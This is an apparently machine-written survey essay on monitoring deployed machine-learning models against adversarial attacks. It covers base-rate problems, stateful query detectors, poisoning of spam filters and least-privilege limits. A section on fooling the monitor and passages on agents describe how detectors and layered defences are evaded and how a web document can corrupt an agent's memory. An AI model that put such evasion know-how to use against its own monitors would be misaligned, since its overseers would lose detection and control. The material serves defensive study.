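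*Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) sets out practices drawn up for a government commission and intended for US national security agencies. It defines "fielding" a system as "deployment, monitoring, and sustainment", so monitoring is part of putting a system into service.

All of these texts combine checks before release with monitoring afterwards, and they largely leave it to others to judge what risk is acceptable. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness. Until the standards are published, providers have to work out for themselves what that means, and the authorities can correct them.

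### Two rival conclusions

Someone can accept every empirical premise and still reject continuous oversight as the answer. A rough formula helps to compare the options. Suppose attackers make $n$ attempts a year and each succeeds with probability $p$. A success costs $h$ per hour until someone notices and stops it after $t$ hours. The expected yearly loss is

$$n \times p \times h \times t$$

With 10 attempts a year, a success rate of 20%, a cost of £1,000 an hour and 50 hours to detection, that comes to £100,000. A more robust model lowers $p$, and monitoring lowers $t$. Cutting the time to detection from 50 hours to 5 would save £90,000 a year, before the cost of the monitoring. But if an attack does all its damage in the first second, as when a car misses a stop sign, $t$ hardly matters, and monitoring can help only by stopping the next attempt.

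One alternative to continuous oversight is to **keep such models out of roles where an attack matters**. The argument for this applies the same premises to the monitor. If the monitor is a learned model, it too has weaknesses that nobody can list, and attackers will adapt to it. If the monitor is a person, a change to an image may be too small to see, and an alert may come after the damage. Oversight can also make matters worse if it persuades an organisation to deploy a model that it would otherwise have rejected. Where someone has a motive to attack and one success would be disastrous, the safest course is to use something else. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* treats an owner's decision that a system isn't worth the risk as a normal result of risk management.

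One reply is that the alternative may be worse. A rule against using models wherever an attack matters would exclude them from malware detection entirely, because malware is itself an attack. Biggio and Roli explain that security companies adopted machine learning partly to catch attacks that nobody had seen before, which a list of known threats cannot do. A detector that can be evaded but stops most malware can be better than none, particularly when there are other protections behind it. The rule is much more persuasive for new roles than for existing ones that already depend on a model. It is strongest where the harm is immediate and irreversible and a simpler method would do, such as using a key card instead of face recognition to open a door.

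**Limiting what a fooled model can do** is meant to reduce the effect of attacks, on the assumption that some will succeed. Security engineers call this principle least privilege, meaning that each part of a system gets only the permissions it needs. An agent that summarises email does not need permission to send money. A spam filter can move suspicious messages to a folder instead of deleting them, so that a victim of the dictionary attack can still recover the lost mail. These limits lower $h$ in the formula.

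Such limits are useful because they do not require anyone to recognise an attack. They block actions the model has no permission to take, whether the cause is an adversarial example, a jailbreak or a backdoor planted years earlier. The limits are also ordinary software, so engineers can test them against a written specification and patch them when they fail. Hu and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their backdoored agents.

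But in some roles the model's decision can itself do harm. If a malware detector wrongly labels a malicious file "legitimate", the file runs, even if the detector has no special permissions. A face recognition gate has to be able to open, so a false match can let the wrong person in. Agents also need permissions to be useful. An agent that can't send email, spend money or run commands is safer, but its owner will be tempted to grant those powers one at a time, and each grant may look reasonable by itself. Many of the weaknesses that Evtimov and colleagues found were in the code around the models, so the limits themselves can also have flaws.

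A sensible owner first asks whether the role needs a learned model, then removes every permission the model can do without, and only then decides how closely to monitor it. Monitoring helps most when attacks take many attempts or do their damage slowly, as with a search for words that get past a spam filter, and least when a single successful input is enough. In that last case, an owner who cannot reduce the harm by design is relying on the model's robustness, and the networks that RobustBench ranks still fail on a large share of attacked images.

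## 2019 to 2026: what monitoring of deployed models catches and misses

The usefulness of monitoring depends on how many attacks it catches and how many false alarms it raises, but there is little good data on either. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement that such monitoring is needed, but calls best practices and validated methods "nascent".

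Most existing monitoring is designed to catch accidental problems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 studies and found that the main concern was models losing accuracy as their data changes. Robustness, which includes behaviour under attack, made up 6% of what was monitored in the academic studies and 2% in blogs, white papers and similar sources.

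### Unusual inputs, drift and retraining

An anomaly detector learns what ordinary inputs look like and flags the rest. In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) built one that learns how an image network's inner layers usually respond to each class. If the network classifies an image as a truck but its inner layers respond in a way that is rare for trucks, the detector flags the image. A change too small for people to see may still produce an unusual response in those layers.

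Anomaly detection can flag harmless inputs because they are new. Evtimov and colleagues point out that a defender may not be able to tell an attack from a real input of a kind missing from the model's training data. Anomaly detection can also miss attacks that use ordinary inputs, such as a backdoor triggered by a common file path.

A drift monitor compares batches of data, such as this week's spam scores and last month's, instead of checking single inputs. It might use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two batches' cumulative distributions. Naveed and colleagues explain that engineers often use drift as a stand-in for accuracy, because the correct labels are seldom available while a system is running. Drift can reveal a large campaign, but a few successful attacks hardly change the totals. If a filter normally marks 40% of 10 million daily messages as spam, 100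 spam messages that slip through lower that share by 0.001 percentage points.

Poison takes effect when the owner retrains the model, so the owner can compare the old and new versions' answers on a trusted set of examples. This would expose the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, but not a backdoor unless the trusted examples happened to contain the trigger. It may also miss gradual poisoning if the owner compares each version only with the one before. In the toy filter described earlier, three pairs of messages moved the threshold from 5 to just past 5.6, in steps of 0.25 or less. An alarm for changes above 0.5 would not go off between consecutive versions, but would if the owner compared the latest version with the original. Only one of the 136 studies in Naveed and colleagues' review tracked how often a team retrained its model or went back to an earlier version.

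### Runs of similar queries

An attacker who cannot see inside a model may send it thousands of slightly different versions of one image, and the series is easier to spot than any single image in it. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed a monitor that stores each account's recent queries. A neural network turns each image into a short list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. If a new query is too close, on average, to its nearest neighbours in the history, the service treats it as part of an attack and cancels the account. The attacker then has to open another, perhaps with a new credit card or phone number. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the difficulty of an attack by the number of accounts it used.

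They set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order. Random photographs rarely resemble each other, but real users may send very similar images, such as stills from a fixed camera. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, tested detectors on such images. The table shows how many sequences of each type, out of 100, each detector flagged when the target was an ImageNet classifier. Every sequence had 50 images.

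| Detector | Attacks | Random photographs | One photograph with varying noise | Camera stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 100 | 18 | 76 | 96 |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-stage detector | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blacklight is an older detector that relies on similarity alone. With its recommended settings, it caught every attack but also flagged nearly all the harmless camera stills. Tuning removed the false alarms, but the detector then missed 59 of the 100 attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) derives this trade-off in a simplified model, where reducing false alarms also lowers the highest detection rate a similarity detector can reach.

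Lee and colleagues developed a two-stage detector that first looks for similar images and then examines the scores the model gave them. An attacker usually chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores in an attack tend to depend on one another. In a longer stream of mixed queries, the detector identified attacks on the ImageNet classifier after about 45 queries on average. Without a defence, the attacks it was tested against can take 20,000 queries or more.

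These results are promising, but the camera scenes may have been easy. Scores might also follow a trend when a camera films a street as it gets dark. In the longer test, the detector's false-alarm rate averaged 6% on ImageNet. That figure is hard to interpret because the paper defines the rate in one place as a share of harmless queries and in another as a share of flagged queries.

A query history also reveals nothing about transfer attacks, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the target receives only the finished example.

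### One real alarm in a thousand

Attacks are rare among the queries to a popular service, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10 million queries a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless queries. Each day the detector raises 99 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in a thousand is real. If a person needs one minute to check each alarm, checking a day's alarms takes about 1,670 hours, a full day's work for more than 200 people.

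In general, if there are $N$ queries including $a$ attacks, and the detector has a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{d\,a}{d\,a + f\,(N-a)}$$

Raising $d$ from 99% to 100% would add a single true alarm per day. Lowering $f$ makes a much bigger difference:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
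| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1 in 2 |

Chen and colleagues' monitor would belong in the second row if its false-positive rate on random photographs held for real traffic. They acknowledge that practical use may require a lower rate, although some earlier detectors of adversarial examples had rates of about 5%.

Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, found it in 10% of the 30 leading security papers they examined. They also surveyed the papers' authors, and 77% of the 49 who replied said the fallacy was common in the field.

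Published detection rates may be too high as well. Arp and colleagues trained an Android malware detector on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores, and it caught 96% of the malware in testing. When all the apps came from Google Play, it caught 85%. The detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so looking at accuracy alone would have hidden most of the problem.

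Grouping queries by account reduces the number of alarms but not the proportion that are false. Suppose the 10 million queries come from 100,000 accounts, one of which sends all 100 attacks. A detector with the same error rates as before would flag about 1,000 legitimate accounts and, almost certainly, the attacker's. About one alarm in a thousand would still be real, but people can review 1,000 accounts much more easily than 100,000 queries.

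A second test raises the share of alarms that are real if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would keep 98 of the 99 true alarms and about 1,000 of the 100,000 false ones, so about one in 11 of the remaining alarms would be real. Two tests for similarity would not achieve this, because both would flag the camera stills.

### What follows an alarm

If only one alarm in a thousand is real, a service that cancels every flagged account will mostly punish innocent users. Asking the user to confirm their identity, or having a person review the case, does less harm when the alarm is false.

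Miller and colleagues suggest having a classifier withhold its result when it detects an attack. This does no harm when the attacker supplied the image and is the only person waiting for the result. When the system has to do something, it can take a cautious action. A self-driving car could slow down, pull over and await instructions, and a voice-controlled machine could go into sleep mode. If an automated medical system flags a scan as possibly tampered with, the hospital should take a new one before anyone makes a diagnosis. However, an attacker who can trigger false alarms at will could exploit these responses, for example by repeatedly stopping the car, which would be an attack on availability.

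If a recent update has poisoned the model, the owner can roll back to a version from before the poisoning began, if they kept one. Rolling back rarely helps against evasion, since the older model probably has similar weaknesses. Retraining on confirmed attacks can block a particular technique, but the owner needs reliable labels. Retraining automatically on flagged inputs or users' corrections gives an attacker another way to influence the model.

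The owner may also report the attack to the authorities or to others who run similar models. Rao and colleagues list the lack of shared information about incidents among the main obstacles to monitoring. European law will eventually require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them, but this requirement does not give providers a way to detect problems.

### Fooling the monitor

Many monitors are themselves learned models, including the network that Chen and colleagues use to compare images, so attackers may be able to fool them too. An adversarial example may transfer from the main model to the monitor, particularly if both learned from similar data. Evtimov and colleagues left open whether one input could fool a screening model and the main model at once. Researchers have evaded many published detectors, including some that examine single inputs and others that examine query histories.

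Defenders reply that an attacker has to get past every layer of protection, and that each one makes an attack harder. Suppose each of three layers stops 90% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, one attack in 1,000 gets through, but if all three miss the same attacks, one in ten does, the same as with a single layer. Layers therefore help most when they rely on different evidence. A similarity test, a limit on what an account may do and a person checking payments are unlikely to miss the same attacks.

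Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Gmail's malware scanning with Google's permission, using only their own accounts as recipients. The scanning had several stages, but later stages depended on the output of one learned component. The researchers fooled that component in 90% of cases and showed that altered malware could pass the whole system. They then developed a defence, which Google has deployed. Against the defended component, a well-resourced attacker who could make nearly four times as many changes succeeded only 20% of the time.

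The stages of a system are not independent layers of defence if one can undermine the next, as the original system's weakness shows. The improvement shows that an imperfect defence can still be useful. Nasr and colleagues argue that the realistic aim is to make the learned component strong enough that it is no longer the easiest part to attack.

An AI agent has more parts to protect than a malware scanner. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) divides an agent system into seven layers, including the underlying model, the agent's memory and its tools, and argues that a control on one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a document an agent finds on the web could corrupt its long-term memory and change its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. A monitor that checks each session separately might detect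 nothing wrong in either one.

Chu sorted 116 papers by the layer they concerned and how long an attack takes to take effect. Of the 28 combinations, seven had no published defence, and researchers had documented attacks in three of those seven. One person did the sorting. The search largely excluded industry talks and reports, so companies may have defences that the survey missed.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

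Spammers have poisoned at least one real mail filter. *Spam or ham?* examined four months of data from a large webmail provider whose users could vote on whether a message was spam. Spammers used bots to control hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The false votes let them keep sending from the same internet addresses for longer, and existing detection methods missed the attack. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had regarded the need to control labels as a practical limit on poisoning, but these spammers gained that control by taking over users' accounts.

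*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes how a team at Silent Break Security discovered that Proofpoint, an email security company, was including its model's outputs in the headers of the emails it scanned. The team showed that these outputs could help an attacker evade the filter. In 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber reported a way to get malware past a learned detector sold by Cylance.

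Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) says that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced attacks on their production systems in the previous three years. However, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that researchers staged many of the "real-world" cases without malice. Researchers' tests of Proofpoint, Cylance and Gmail showed that the systems were vulnerable, but not that criminals were using the same methods.

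Chu cites two cases from 2025 and 2026 as confirmation that attackers are exploiting agents: an espionage campaign carried out with AI, which Anthropic disclosed, and ShadowPrompt, a vulnerability in a browser extension for Anthropic's Claude. The campaign is evidence of real misuse, but finding a vulnerability does not by itself show that anyone exploited it.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that people who attack learned systems mostly use simple tactics. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A security company also gave them data from a phishing detector in everyday use. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 web pages, or about 290 a day, and experts had to check them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training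 data. In 100 pages examined more closely for the paper, the phishers had relied on tricks known for decades.

This sample included only pages near the decision boundary, so it could not have contained every successful attack. If an attack like the one from 2013 had pushed a page's score well past the boundary, the detector would have confidently accepted the page, and nobody would have sent it to an expert. Apruzzese and colleagues say that they cannot yet prove that real attackers never compute gradients. Still, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reaches a judgement similar to that of *Real Attackers* about network intrusion detectors, because outsiders normally cannot see the model or send it test queries.

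Skilled attackers may not need gradients. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A monitor that waits for thousands of queries would miss them. Apruzzese and colleagues note that research papers usually measure the effort of an attack in queries and leave out the human time it takes. They also describe Facebook's spam defences, which put fast checks first to block attacks at scale and reserve deep learning mainly for the few cases that reach the last layer. The final decision is delayed, so spammers get little feedback. This description is evidence of how a large company organises its defences, but it does not measure how well they work.

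An owner with limited resources should therefore watch first for simple tricks, hijacked accounts and sudden changes in the feedback that trains the model. Gradient attacks deserve more attention when outsiders can obtain a copy of the model, as they could with the component in Gmail.

People can also check a sample of the inputs that the model accepted with confidence, which trigger no alarm. But with 100 attacks among 10 million queries, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing even one. Reports from users who received the malware or the phishing link are a better guide to which inputs to check.
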